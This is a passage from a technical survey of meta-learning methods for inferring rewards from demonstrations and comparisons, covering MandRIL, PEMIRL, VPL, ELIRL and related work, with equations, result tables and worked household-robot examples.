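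A neural network can gain more from a learned starting point, because its starting parameters also determine how its whole output changes in response to a few data points. Finn and colleagues trained networks on sine waves of varying height and phase. After average training, a network overfitted badly when it adapted to a new wave from five points. The MAML network adapted well, and it could predict the other half of the wave even when all five points lay in one half of the range. They also tested simulated running robots, where the network was a policy and each task was to run at a different speed or in a different direction. In these tests, average training was sometimes worse than starting from random parameters.

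The outer update differentiates through the inner one, so it involves second derivatives. When Finn and colleagues left these out, accuracy on a test of classifying images from one example per class fell only from 48.7% to 48.1%, and the computation became about a third faster.

### Maximum entropy IRL inside the loop

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied MAML to reward inference. In their method, MandRIL, a neural network $r_\theta$ computes the reward from an image, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations under the maximum entropy model. Its gradient is

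$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta)=J_\theta\left(\mathbb E_\theta[\mu]-\mu_D\right)$$

Here $\mu_D$ lists how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action there, and $\mathbb E_\theta[\mu]$ lists how often the maximum entropy policy for the current reward would do so. As in the penalised gridworld method, the reward rises where the demonstrator goes more often than the policy does. The matrix $J_\theta$ holds the derivatives of every reward with respect to every parameter and converts the desired changes in reward into changes in the parameters. Since the network computes rewards from how a place looks, raising the reward on one square of dirt tends to raise it on others too.

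MandRIL takes this gradient once for the inner update and again, at the adapted parameters $\phi$, for the held-out demonstrations. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the starting point:

$$\nabla_\theta L^{\text{held-out}}(\phi)=\left(I-\alpha H-\alpha J_\theta D J_\theta^\top\right)J_\phi\left(\mathbb E_\phi[\mu]-\mu_{\text{held-out}}\right)$$

Everything to the right of the large bracket is the ordinary IRL gradient after adaptation. The bracket measures how a small change in the starting point affects the result of the inner update. $H$ contains the second derivatives of the reward network, weighted by the mismatch in visits, and $D$ describes how visits change with rewards.

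Xu and colleagues define $D$ as a diagonal matrix, so it covers only how the reward for a state and action affects visits to that same state and action. This is an approximation, because a robot that stops crossing the rug has to go somewhere else, so the reward for crossing the rug also affects visits to other states. The approximation may do little harm, since Finn and colleagues lost little performance when they dropped second derivatives altogether, although that test was on image classification.

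The expected visits take the most computation. MandRIL computes them by dynamic programming, which requires a finite set of states and the transition probabilities of every source task and the new task. Each source task in a batch needs at least two rounds of planning, one for the starting reward and one for the adapted reward. Xu and colleagues used batches of 16 tasks in their first experiment, so each change to the starting point required at least 32 rounds. They leave tasks with unknown transition probabilities for future work.

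### How much the learned start helps

That experiment used SpriteWorld, a family of navigation tasks on pictures built from video game graphics. Each task has one goal object and two obstacles, drawn from a hundred objects, and the penalty is 8 for an obstacle, 2 for a square of grass and 1 for dirt. Xu and colleagues meta-trained on 1,000 tasks. In each of 32 test tasks, the system received demonstrations in one picture and then had to act in another. The second picture had the same objects in new places, so a reward fitted only to the demonstrated route would fail.

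MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, even when the objects had never appeared in meta-training. Training a new network from scratch for each task did much worse with few demonstrations but caught up at about 20. None of the other methods caught up. Two of them fed the demonstrations into a network as extra input and had no separate procedure for adapting to a task. They mostly fitted the demonstrated picture and failed on the new one.

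The other experiment took place in simulated houses. The robot had to walk to an object or a room, or pick up an object and carry it somewhere. Every pixel in its images was labelled with a type of object, so it did not have to learn to recognise objects. The experiment used 1,004 source tasks and five demonstrations of each new task. The table gives the percentage of new tasks that the robot completed.

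| Method | Carrying, known houses | Walking, known houses | All tasks, known houses | All tasks, unseen houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 65.4 | 76.5 |
| Average training, then fine-tuning | 37.3 | 83.7 | 60.8 | 73.3 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 77.3 | 82.6 |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0 | 35.3 | 20.7 | 25.3 |

MandRIL's total of 77.3% in known houses doesn't fit its figures for the two kinds of task. The totals in the other rows imply that about half the tasks in those houses involved carrying, which would make MandRIL's total about 72%. The same calculation for unseen houses gives about 80% instead of 82.6%. MandRIL is still the best method in every column, but its lead over training from scratch in known houses is probably closer to 6 points than to 12, and most of that lead comes from the carrying tasks.

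The last row resembles the example of the two homes. The starting reward on its own fails at about four tasks in five, so its value lies in how it adapts to demonstrations. It would mislead anyone who read it as a description of what people in these houses generally want.

Average training did worse than training from scratch, 60.8% against 65.4%. This is *negative transfer*, in which learning from other tasks makes a system do worse on a task than if it had started from nothing. The drop appears in every column and is largest for carrying tasks in unseen houses, where success fell from 48.1% to 38.3%. Xu and colleagues found the same effect in SpriteWorld, where training on a single source task made no difference but training on all of them hurt performance. The house results are averages over three random seeds, without margins of error, but chance is an unlikely explanation because both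 experiments found the same effect.

The source tasks were sound. Their demonstrations came from competent experts, and MandRIL used the same data to improve on training from scratch. Average training did harm because it combined the tasks into a starting point that five demonstrations could not correct. Training from scratch was also a strong baseline here, because the robot could use every view in a house, more than 2,000 images on average, even when the demonstrations were few.

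### In what sense a starting point is a prior

A system that takes only a few gradient steps cannot get far from where it started. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) showed in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* that if the loss is quadratic, those steps lead exactly to the most probable estimate under a normal prior centred on the starting point.

The rug weight shows why. Let the start be $\mu$, and let one demonstration give a reading $\bar y$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, so that the loss is $(\theta-\bar y)^2/2\sigma^2$. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to $\bar y$ by $1-\alpha/\sigma^2$. After $k$ steps the estimate is

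$$\theta_k=w\,\bar y+(1-w)\,\mu,\qquad w=1-\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{\sigma^2}\right)^k$$

This is the formula for partial pooling again, with another expression for the own-data weight $w$. Setting the two expressions equal gives the variance of the corresponding prior:

$$\tau^2=\sigma^2\left[\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-k}-1\right]$$

Take the earlier numbers, a start of −5, a reading of −9 and a noise variance of 4, with a step size of 1.

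| Gradient steps $k$ | Own-data weight $w$ | Estimate | Variance of the matching prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −6.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −7.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.94 | −8.8 | 67 |
| 20 | 1.00 | −9.0 | 1,257 |

The outer update learns the mean of the prior from the source tasks, which makes MAML a kind of empirical Bayes. The width of the prior depends on the step size and the number of steps, which people usually choose by hand. Grant and colleagues point out that a system could instead learn a matrix of step sizes from the source tasks, which would also capture how the parameters vary together.

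The match is misleading in one respect even in this simple case. MandRIL averages the visits over all demonstrations, so extra demonstrations don't increase the weight on a task's own data, as with Gleave and Habryka's gradient. The user has to take more steps to give more data more influence. Xu and colleagues took more steps on new tasks than in meta-training, and performance kept improving up to 20 steps.

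For deep networks, the correspondence is loose. The loss isn't quadratic, so the point reached after a few steps need not be the most probable point of any posterior with a normal prior. Xu and colleagues call this interpretation a coarse approximation. A normal distribution over network parameters is also a poor guide to which rewards are plausible, because equal changes to two parameters can have very different effects on the reward. Gleave and Habryka gave up penalising parameters for this reason.

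The result is also a single reward network, with no measure of uncertainty. A cautious robot that plans for the worst of several plausible rewards would need a way to generate those rewards. Grant and colleagues therefore added an approximate posterior, a normal distribution around the adapted parameters whose width depends on the curvature of the loss. On sine waves, its samples spread out where the data points were uninformative, as they should. On the one-example image test, accuracy was 49.4% against 48.7% for plain MAML, a gap well within the margin of error, and training took nine hours instead of five. They add that the approximation is inaccurate if the true distribution has several peaks. It would have two if owners were either careless or careful about their rugs and the robot could not yet tell which.

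### When the dynamics are unknown

A robot arm moves through a continuous space, so nobody can list its transition probabilities in a table. Gleave and Habryka, working at about the same time as Xu and colleagues, tried meta-learning in this setting with *adversarial IRL*. This approximate method trains a reward network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a policy's, while training the policy to earn that reward. It needs only a simulator to train the policy in, not the transition probabilities.

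For the outer loop they chose Reptile, a cheaper relative of MAML. It picks a source task, runs $N$ steps of adversarial IRL from the current start $\phi$ to reach parameters $\theta_N$, and moves the start part of the way there:

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi+\alpha(\theta_N-\phi)$$

With one step ($N=1$), this would be average training. With two or more, it approximates the version of MAML without second derivatives, because the later gradients are computed at parameters that have already begun to adapt.

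Gleave and Habryka tested this on a car in a valley with a flag on the hill at each end. Reaching the correct flag earned 100 points, and reaching the other lost 100. In the easy version, the correct flag was always on the same side within a task. Meta-learning worked, but adversarial IRL also worked with a single demonstration of the new task alone, so there was nothing to gain from other tasks. In the hard version, the correct flag had a fixed colour and changed sides at random. Adversarial IRL on a single task could not reliably find a good solution even with 100 demonstrations, and the meta-learned version also failed.

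Reptile learns from the end points of the inner loop. If the inner loop makes no steady progress on any source task, averaging those end points is useless, and more source tasks wouldn't help. Gleave and Habryka attribute the lack of steady progress to the expert's behaviour, which splits into two different kinds of trajectory, left and right. They suspect that adversarial training captures one kind and misses the other, as often happens with image generators trained in a similar way.

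They also found that the learned reward usually failed to train a new policy from random parameters, even where the jointly trained policy did well. The reward network had adjusted to one particular policy during training, so the reward passed on to later tasks only partly described the goal. *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks* (2021) later combined meta-learning with adversarial IRL for self-driving cars that have to react to the vehicles around them.

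### Learning from comparisons instead

Learning from comparisons avoids much of this difficulty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one clip to another depends only on the rewards along the two clips, so the inner update needs neither planning nor transition probabilities. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) used MAML with comparisons for robot arms.

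Meta-training used ten kinds of task from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot jobs such as opening drawers. On a new task, the robot practises with the current reward, and a person periodically compares two clips, chosen because several copies of the reward network make conflicting predictions about them. After each batch of answers, the method resets the reward network to its learned start and adapts it again to all the answers so far, which worked better than continuing from the current parameters. The reset resembles recomputing a posterior from the original prior, so later answers don't have to undo the effects of earlier ones. If the network still can't predict 95% of the answers after 40 steps from the learned start, ordinary training takes over, so the new task's data can override the prior.

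Hejna and Sadigh tested six new tasks with 200 to 2,500 simulated answers each, a twentieth of the maximum that an earlier method, PEBBLE, had used. The robot solved almost all the tasks nearly every time, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few answers. But meta-training beforehand used 1.5 million comparisons, 6,000 for each of 25 variations of ten kinds of task, all supplied by a program that knew the true rewards. The method would suit a manufacturer that already has rewards or demonstrations for many jobs, but not one that would have to ask people 1.5 million questions.

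A new task requires so few comparisons that a person can answer them. One experienced user trained simulated robots on four tasks with between 36 and 100 comparisons each, and the meta-learned reward did better than PEBBLE on most of the tasks. When three more people tried one of these tasks, results began to get worse once fewer than 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward.

Hejna and Sadigh also moved policies from simulation to a real robot arm, which had to reach a target point or push a block to one. The average final distance from the target ranged from 5.6 to 18.8 centimetres, compared with 10.5 to 28 for PEBBLE. That is a clear improvement, but none of these averages meets their own standard for success, which was 2.5 centimetres for reaching and 5 for pushing.

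The learned starting point had a drawback when the task was closing a door. The source tasks had made the reward network favour grasping objects, so it encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first. PEBBLE lacked this bias and made some progress by slamming the arm into the door. Hejna and Sadigh count this as a case where the prior constrained the reward too much, though a robot's owner might well prefer that it use the handle. They expect training from scratch to work better on a new task very unlike the source tasks, but they did not test this. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review, also warns that learned starting parameters can harm adaptation to unfamiliar tasks, and suggests keeping several sets and choosing among them.

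### A reward for one new task

Meta-training takes a lot of work up front, which is worthwhile when there are many later tasks to learn. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) considers a robot that has to learn only one new task. The robot has a few demonstrations of that task and many recordings of related ones, but it can practise only in the new task's environment. For example, a manufacturer might have recordings of cleaning from many homes but be unable to rebuild those homes for training.

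Their method, MPG, has no learned starting point. It builds the reward for the new task from two parts:

$$R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=d(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\left[p(s_t)-p(s_{t+1})\right]$$

The term $d$ represents what the tasks share. It comes from a network that receives a demonstration, a state and an action, and estimates the probability that an expert at the demonstrated task would take that action in that state. The network trains on all the tasks at once. A state-action pair counts as a match if it comes from the same task as the demonstration, and as a mismatch if it comes from a different task or from the robot's own attempts.

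The term $p$ estimates how many steps the robot is from reaching a state in the new task's demonstrations, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes $p$ up in the states that the robot visits, but $p$ must be close to 0 in demonstrated states, and one step can lower it only by a small fixed amount. A single mistake, such as dropping a block, can raise it by more. As with potential shaping, the differences between steps cancel, so over an episode they add up to $\lambda$ times the progress from the first state to the last. The robot therefore gains nothing by wandering off and coming back.

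Liu and Zhang tested MPG on a maze, a block-stacking task and seven other manipulation tasks, with 2 to 25 demonstrations of each. MPG succeeded 81.2% of the time on average. The best alternative overall, which copies actions directly and infers no reward, averaged 40.7%. PEMIRL, a meta-learning method that infers a hidden task variable from a demonstration, averaged 11.0%.

That last comparison is weaker evidence against meta-learning than it seems. All methods had a fixed amount of training, and PEMIRL had to divide its share among many tasks, while the test counted only one. PEMIRL was also the only method that did not start with a policy copied from demonstrations. Liu and Zhang did not test MandRIL, so nobody knows how a learned starting point would have done on these tasks.

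Without the recordings of other tasks, success in most environments fell to about what the distance term achieves alone. A few related tasks were enough in block stacking, where going from two to four helped but going from four to eight did not. As in SpriteWorld, the benefit shrank as the new task's own data grew. With 200 demonstrations, MPG averaged 85% on five tasks, compared with 70% for three ordinary methods, but Liu and Zhang no longer claim a clear advantage with that much data.

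MPG's reward has the same weakness that Gleave and Habryka found in adversarial IRL. It develops together with one policy, so it cannot be used to train another policy from scratch. A manufacturer using MPG would have to repeat the whole training in every home. With MandRIL, it could install the same starting point in every home if it knew each home's dynamics.

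## A hidden task variable inferred from one demonstration

MandRIL adjusts the parameters of its reward network for every new home. A manufacturer could instead train one reward network $f(s,a,m)$ for all homes and keep its parameters fixed, with the extra input $m$ standing for the task. A second network, the *inference network* $q(m\mid\tau)$, takes a demonstration $\tau$ and outputs a probability distribution over $m$. In a new home, the robot passes one demonstration through the inference network and feeds the resulting $m$ into $f$, which gives it a reward for that home without further training of either network. Liu and Zhang call such methods context-based, as opposed to gradient-based methods like MandRIL.

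In the rug example, a designer could write $f$ by hand, with $-1$ for each step and $-m$ for each rug square, so that $m$ is the rug penalty. In practice, $m$ is usually a short list of numbers whose meaning is determined by training, such as the coordinates of a goal. If $m$ could take only $K$ values, each value would correspond to one group, as in the mixture models.

The shared prior is the range of rewards that $f$ can produce as $m$ varies, together with a distribution $p(m)$ over that range. If $m$ consists of three numbers, these rewards form at most a three-dimensional surface in a space of possible rewards that may have thousands of dimensions. A single demonstration can be enough because it only has to locate the new task on this surface. Rewards off the surface have probability zero. As in empirical Bayes, the method fits $f$ to the source tasks and then treats it as exact.

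### Training on unlabelled demonstrations

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEMIRL, which learns both networks from demonstrations of different tasks without task labels. The meta-learning methods of Xu and colleagues and of Gleave and Habryka need demonstrations sorted by task. PEMIRL also doesn't need the transition probabilities, because it builds on adversarial IRL.

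PEMIRL adds $m$ to every part of the classifier in adversarial IRL, which then gives this probability that an action came from the expert and not from the policy $\pi$:

$$D(s,a,m)=\frac{\exp f(s,a,m)}{\exp f(s,a,m)+\pi(a\mid s,m)}$$

The policy trains to maximise $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a,m)-\log\pi(a\mid s,m)$. This is the learned reward plus a bonus for unlikely actions, so the policy stays somewhat random, as the maximum entropy model requires. Training repeats these steps:

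1. Draw two batches of demonstrations and use the inference network to get an $m$ for each demonstration.
2. For each $m$ from the first batch, run the policy for a whole episode with that $m$ as a fixed input.
3. Adjust the inference network so that it recovers $m$ better from the trajectories the policy has just produced.
4. Adjust $f$ so that different values of $m$ lead to trajectories that are easier to tell apart.
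5. Adjust $f$ again so that the classifier separates the second batch of demonstrations from the policy's trajectories.
6. Train the policy on the current reward.

Yu and colleagues build $f$ from a reward that depends on the state and $m$, and a potential shaping term. The shaping term can absorb anything that only helps the policy in the training environment, which should leave the goal in the reward.

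### Why the reward needs a reason to use the variable

Without steps 3 and 4, the reward network $f$ could ignore $m$ and learn one average reward for all tasks. The inference network's output would then have no effect on the reward, and if that output were noise, using it would not improve $f$.

Yu and colleagues prevent this by maximising the *mutual information* $I(m;\tau)$, which measures how much a trajectory reveals about the $m$ that produced it. Computing it requires the true posterior $p(m\mid\tau)$, which is not available. But they also want $q$ to be close to that posterior, and when they subtract a penalty for the difference, the posterior cancels:

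$$I(m;\tau)-\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(m\mid\tau)}{q(m\mid\tau)}\right]=\mathbb E\left[\log q(m\mid\tau)\right]-\mathbb E\left[\log p(m)\right]$$

The last term doesn't depend on either network, so training only has to maximise $\mathbb E[\log q(m\mid\tau)]$, which measures how well the inference network recovers $m$ from trajectories generated using $m$.

Suppose $m$ has two equally common values. If the reward ignores $m$, the inference network can do no better than chance, and the score is $\ln 0.5=-0.69$. If the two values mean rug penalties of 0 and 2, the best possible score from one trip through the first room is −0.37. With penalties of 0 and 10 it would be −0.19, so maximizing this term alone would exaggerate the differences between owners. The adversarial part of the training counteracts this, because the exaggerated behavior would not match the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues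 gave the mutual-information term a weight of only 0.1 in all their experiments.

### Copying behaviour and inferring the goal

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL on four kinds of simulated task. A point had to go round a barrier to a goal, a four-legged "ant" had to walk forwards or backwards, and a robot arm had to sweep an object or push a mug to a target. Each method received one demonstration per test task. Two of the baselines, Meta-IL and Meta-InfoGAIL, infer $m$ in the same way but aim to learn a policy. Meta-IL copies the expert's actions, and Meta-InfoGAIL adds adversarial training. The table gives average returns.

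| Method | Point maze | Ant | Sweeping | Pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL without $m$ | −18.2 | 128 | −152.8 | −51.6 |
| Meta-IL | −6.7 | 219 | −89.0 | −28.1 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.7 | 872 | −87.1 | −27.6 |
| PEMIRL | −7.4 | 846 | −74.2 | −27.2 |
| Expert | −5.2 | 969 | −50.9 | −23.4 |

Adversarial IRL without $m$ is complete pooling, and it did badly everywhere. The three methods with $m$ performed about equally well, except that Meta-IL failed on the ant. So if the robot only has to repeat a familiar kind of job in a familiar environment, inferring a reward is little better than inferring a policy.

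The second experiment changed the environment after the demonstration. Yu and colleagues moved the barrier in the maze to the other side, and they shortened and disabled the ant's two front legs. The goal stayed the same, but the demonstrated behaviour no longer achieved it.

| What the robot did | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Used Meta-IL's policy | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| Used PEMIRL's own policy | −28.9 | −46.8 |
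| Trained a new policy on the reward from adversarial IRL without $m$ | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| Trained a new policy on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

PEMIRL's own policy failed along with the others, and only retraining on the inferred reward worked. After retraining, the point in the maze nearly matched the expert, and the ant achieved a little under half the expert's return. Such retraining had usually failed with Gleave and Habryka's adversarial IRL rewards. Although PEMIRL needed only one demonstration to infer the reward, retraining on it took 5.4 million simulated steps in the maze and 18 million for the ant, compared with 4 and 15 million for the true reward.

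In a separate test on the shifted maze, PEMIRL's return was −14.1 with the mutual-information term. Without the term it was −39.2, which is worse than adversarial IRL with no $m$. The −14.1 doesn't match the −9.0 in the main comparison, and Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Changing the length of $m$ from three numbers to one or five gave returns of −10.6 and −15.4, respectively, so the method doesn't depend much on choosing the right length.

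### Several demonstrations, skills and crowds

One demonstration often doesn't identify the task, so *SMILe* (Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, 2019) lets the inference network combine several. It sorts the training demonstrations by task and trains the inference network as part of the classifier, which decides whether an action fits the task in the accompanying demonstrations. SMILe also reuses old trajectories, which saves computation, and can learn from demonstrations that record states but not actions. It outputs a policy, so it can't retrain on an inferred reward as PEMIRL can.

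In one test, a simulated runner had to match the demonstrator's speed. With four demonstrations per training task, SMILe's average error was 0.18, compared with 0.93 for copying actions. In another, the tasks differed in the dynamics of a walking robot, and SMILe inferred enough about them from a single demonstration to do much better than a policy trained on the standard robot. A harder test required a simulated ant to choose between two places according to a hidden rule about two lists of numbers. Each demonstration gave one example of the rule. With up to eight examples, SMILe chose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

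*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) adds a second hidden variable for long tasks. While $m$ stays fixed for the whole task, this variable can change at every step and selects a skill, such as walking in one direction. All tasks share the skills, and the demonstrations need no labels for either variable. In a simulated kitchen with 24 possible sequences of four chores, the method scored 353 out of 400, compared with 84 without $m$. It beat PEMIRL and SMILe on all four of the paper's long tasks. However, the tests gave the robot the correct $m$, so they measure how well it performs a known task, not how well it infers the task from a demonstration.

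Taxi drivers affect one another's earnings, so their rewards depend on where the other drivers are. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends PEMIRL to such populations by summarising them as the share of members in each state. The paper applies the method to taxi records from part of New York, with two possible values of $m$ for two kinds of driver. On recorded passenger demand, the resulting prices and driving policy raised average profit by 2.3% to 3.4% over an earlier model, but served slightly fewer passengers. The profit function used to calculate these figures also assumed two kinds of driver, which favours the new method.

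*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), which evaluates IRL on Arctic shipping, raises a wider objection to the benchmarks in this field. Their designers build in the hidden variation, so a good score shows that a method can recover it, but not that a hidden variable is needed to explain natural behaviour. The taxi study used natural data, but its profit figures don't show whether two kinds of driver explain the recorded trips better than one.

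### A person's preferences from a few comparisons

The same design works when each task is one person's preferences and the evidence is a set of comparisons. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, developed this version, VPL. The inference network takes a few of a person's answers, $C$, and outputs a normal distribution over $m$. The reward $f(s,m)$ then has to predict the person's answer $y$ to another comparison by the Bradley–Terry formula. Training maximises

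$$\mathbb E_{m\sim q(m\mid C)}\left[\log P(y\mid s_A,s_B,m)\right]-\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(m\mid C)\,\|\,p(m)\big)$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two options and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the inferred distribution is from the prior $p(m)$. If the answers in $C$ reveal little, moving away from the prior doesn't improve the predictions enough to pay for the penalty, so $m$ stays close to what is typical. This is partial pooling again, and the weight $\eta$ influences how strong it is.

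The penalty can also make $m$ useless. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports cases in which VPL's reward network did not use $m$. In these cases, reversing all of a person's answers hardly changed the inferred distribution. Poddar and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.0001 in one of their language experiments and to zero in the other. With $\eta=0$, nothing keeps $m$ near a typical value, and the shared prior is only the range of rewards the network has learned.

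Comparisons also leave the rewards for different people on different scales, which makes it hard to train one policy for everyone. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced the reward of a state with the average probability that the person would prefer it to other states, which always lies between 0 and 1. In simulated homes and mazes, a single reward for all users either averaged their goals or matched the majority's, while VPL mostly found the right goal for each user. When the robot picked the questions expected to reveal the most about $m$, it performed as well with half as many answers.

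The language-model experiments measured how often the learned reward predicted a simulated user's choice between two texts. In the first dataset, all users like birds best and rabbits least but disagree about dogs and cats. The other datasets use scored answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and each simulated user cares about a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty.

| Data and language model | Single reward | VPL |
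|---|---|---|
| Dogs against cats, GPT-2 | 63.3% | 100% |
| Two users, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Two users, Llama 2 | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Four users, GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

With two users, the single reward could predict at most half of the votes, because Poddar and colleagues had removed every pair of answers on which the users agreed, leaving one vote for each side of every pair. VPL's gain over the single reward was much smaller with four users, whose tastes overlap, so some questions don't help to tell them apart. On data from only one user, VPL and the single reward were both about 77% accurate, so including $m$ does little harm when it isn't needed. VPL was also still more accurate than the single reward when a quarter of the answers given to the inference network were wrong.

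Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they had to invent their users because no large, realistic dataset from diverse people existed yet. Their new users also have the same kinds of taste as the training users.

### When no value of the variable fits

Yu and colleagues assume that every new task comes from the same $p(m)$ as the source tasks, and their test tasks fit that assumption. The ant has only two tasks, and both appear in training. The SMILe runner trained at speeds from 0 to 3 and was tested at speeds from 0.05 to 2.95. None of these experiments tests a new task outside the learned range, but we can work out what would happen for the rug.

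Suppose that $m$ can express only the two rug penalties found in the nine homes of the Dirichlet process example, which are 0 in six homes and 2 in three. A tenth owner, who has an antique rug and a penalty of 10, takes the detour in the second room. This detour is very unlikely under either a penalty of 0 or a penalty of 2, but Bayes' rule compares only these two, and it gives the penalty of 2 a probability of 96%. After a second detour, the probability is 99.9%. With a penalty of 2, the best route in that room is straight across the rug, so the robot drives over the rug even though the owner has just demonstrated the detour.

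With the Dirichlet process, the robot could attribute this detour to a new kind of owner, but the inference network cannot. Before the demonstration, the model gave this detour a probability of less than one in a thousand, which should have been a warning. But $q(m\mid\tau)$ doesn't reflect that low probability, because it is normalized to sum to one over the values of $m$. The spread of $q$ measures only doubt about which familiar task this is, and here there is almost none.

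VPL has the same problem with a person who loves rabbits. In the pet data, both groups of users in training rank rabbits last, and the inference network receives only answers about dogs and cats. The new person's answers place them in one of the two groups, and either way the reward ranks rabbits last. Questions about rabbits would reveal the mistake, but they are never asked because they did not distinguish between users in training.

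Real networks may behave less predictably than exact Bayesian inference. If $m$ is continuous, an unusual demonstration can produce a value beyond those seen in training, and $f$ then has to extrapolate. This might work for a goal slightly further away than those in training, but training doesn't ensure that it will. Gradient-based adaptation is less rigid because enough steps on the new task's data can move the reward outside the range of the source tasks.

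Chen, Tamboli and colleagues state that policies from earlier context-based methods don't transfer to tasks outside the training distribution. Reusing the low-level skills from their own method sped up learning considerably in new mazes. But in those tests the environment gave the robot a reward for reaching the goal, so the robot didn't have to infer an unfamiliar reward.

Existing parts of these methods could be used to check for poor fit. PEMIRL's policy gives a probability for every demonstrated action, and if all the probabilities are very low even for the best $m$, the task is probably unfamiliar. For VPL, one could hold back some of a person's answers and test whether the reward inferred from the rest predicts them. Poddar and colleagues suggest that their model could help identify rare behaviour, and that a system could refuse to answer when its uncertainty stays high, but they did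 not test either idea. Refusing to answer under high uncertainty would not help with the antique rug, because the robot's confidence is already 96% after one demonstration.

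## Rewards as weighted sums of shared components

In PEMIRL and VPL, a neural network determines how the task variable $m$ affects the reward. A weighted sum is simpler. The system learns $K$ reward functions, called *components*, from all the tasks together, and the only thing that belongs to task $i$ is its weights on them:

$$r_i(s,a)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\,\phi_k(s,a)$$

The components serve the same purpose as the hand-chosen features in the first rug example, except that the system learns them. If each task's weight is all on a single component, the model reduces to groups with identical rewards. If a task's weight can be spread across several components, a home can resemble some homes in how its residents want rugs treated and others in how much noise they tolerate.

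Suppose the robot describes each home by 200 features. Fitting a thousand homes separately takes 200,000 weights. With five shared components, the components take 5 × 200 numbers and the homes take 5 × 1,000 weights, for a total of 6,000. Once the system knows the components, a new home adds five unknowns instead of 200, so a few demonstrations may be enough.

As with hand-chosen features, the model is limited to rewards in the *span* of the components, the set of all their weighted sums.

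Suppose owners in every source home who mind wheel marks on the rug mind them just as much on the parquet. The system then learns one component that penalises both equally. A new owner has a rug penalty of 10 and doesn't care about the parquet. If the demonstrations are equally informative about the two surfaces, the best-fitting weight gives both a penalty of 5. More demonstrations make the robot more confident in this estimate but don't correct it. With partial pooling, the estimate would approach the truth as demonstrations accumulated, because the weight on the owner's own data would approach 1.

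### Lifelong inverse reinforcement learning

A household robot meets its tasks one after another, so it can't learn all the components in advance. Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018), in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method for this situation, called ELIRL. They write the reward weights of task $t$ as $\theta^{(t)}=Ls^{(t)}$. The columns of the matrix $L$ are the components, and $s^{(t)}$ is the task's *code*, its list of weights. A Laplace prior pushes most entries of the code to zero, so each task uses only a few components. For each new task, the method does the following:

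1. Run ordinary maximum entropy IRL on the task alone, which gives an estimate $\alpha$.
2. Sample paths from the resulting policy to estimate a matrix $H$, which measures how precisely the demonstrations determine each part of $\alpha$.
3. Find the code $s$ that minimises

$$(\alpha-Ls)^\top H(\alpha-Ls)+\mu\lVert s\rVert_1$$

4. Adjust $L$ so that it fits the estimates from all tasks so far.

$H$ is the curvature that determined the degree of pooling in the rug example. Where the demonstrations provide little information about the reward, a mismatch between $\alpha$ and $Ls$ is penalized only slightly, and the components supply the missing part. However, Mendez and colleagues divide the log-likelihood by the number of demonstrations, so the pull of the Laplace prior doesn't weaken as a task's own data grow. Gleave and Habryka's gradient had the same problem.

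Step 4 also changes the rewards of earlier tasks, since these depend on $L$. The change can help a task even without new demonstrations, but it can also hurt, because the task's code was chosen for the old components. Mendez and colleagues therefore let the robot repeat step 3 when it returns to an earlier task, which takes little compute because it needs no planning.

ELIRL was tested on two sets of 100 simulated tasks. In Objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid, coloured objects make the cells around them good or bad, and each task assigns random values to two to four of five colours. In the other set, 100 motorway drivers differ in how strongly they prefer a certain lane and speed. Once ELIRL had seen enough tasks, it learned more accurate rewards than single-task maximum entropy IRL, and with updated codes it also outperformed a stronger single-task method based on Gaussian processes. In Objectworld,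 ELIRL took 17 seconds per task, compared with 16.6 for maximum entropy IRL and 1,008 for the Gaussian process method.

To measure how learning later tasks affected earlier ones, Mendez and colleagues compared each task's error when ELIRL first learned it with its error after all 100 tasks. The error fell for most earlier tasks. With the original codes, it rose for some of the earliest, but updating the codes reduced these increases and made the improvements larger. The learned components also made sense, as each covered the surroundings of one or a few colours.

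These tasks suit the method unusually well because every Objectworld reward is a sum of a few colour effects. Mendez and colleagues also used their knowledge of the environments to choose the number of components. ELIRL has an advantage over the methods below because it keeps updating its components as new tasks arrive, while those methods freeze theirs beforehand. The owner who cares only about the rug would change $L$ a little, and if enough such owners followed, the robot could learn to separate rugs from parquet.

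### Language-model users as tasks

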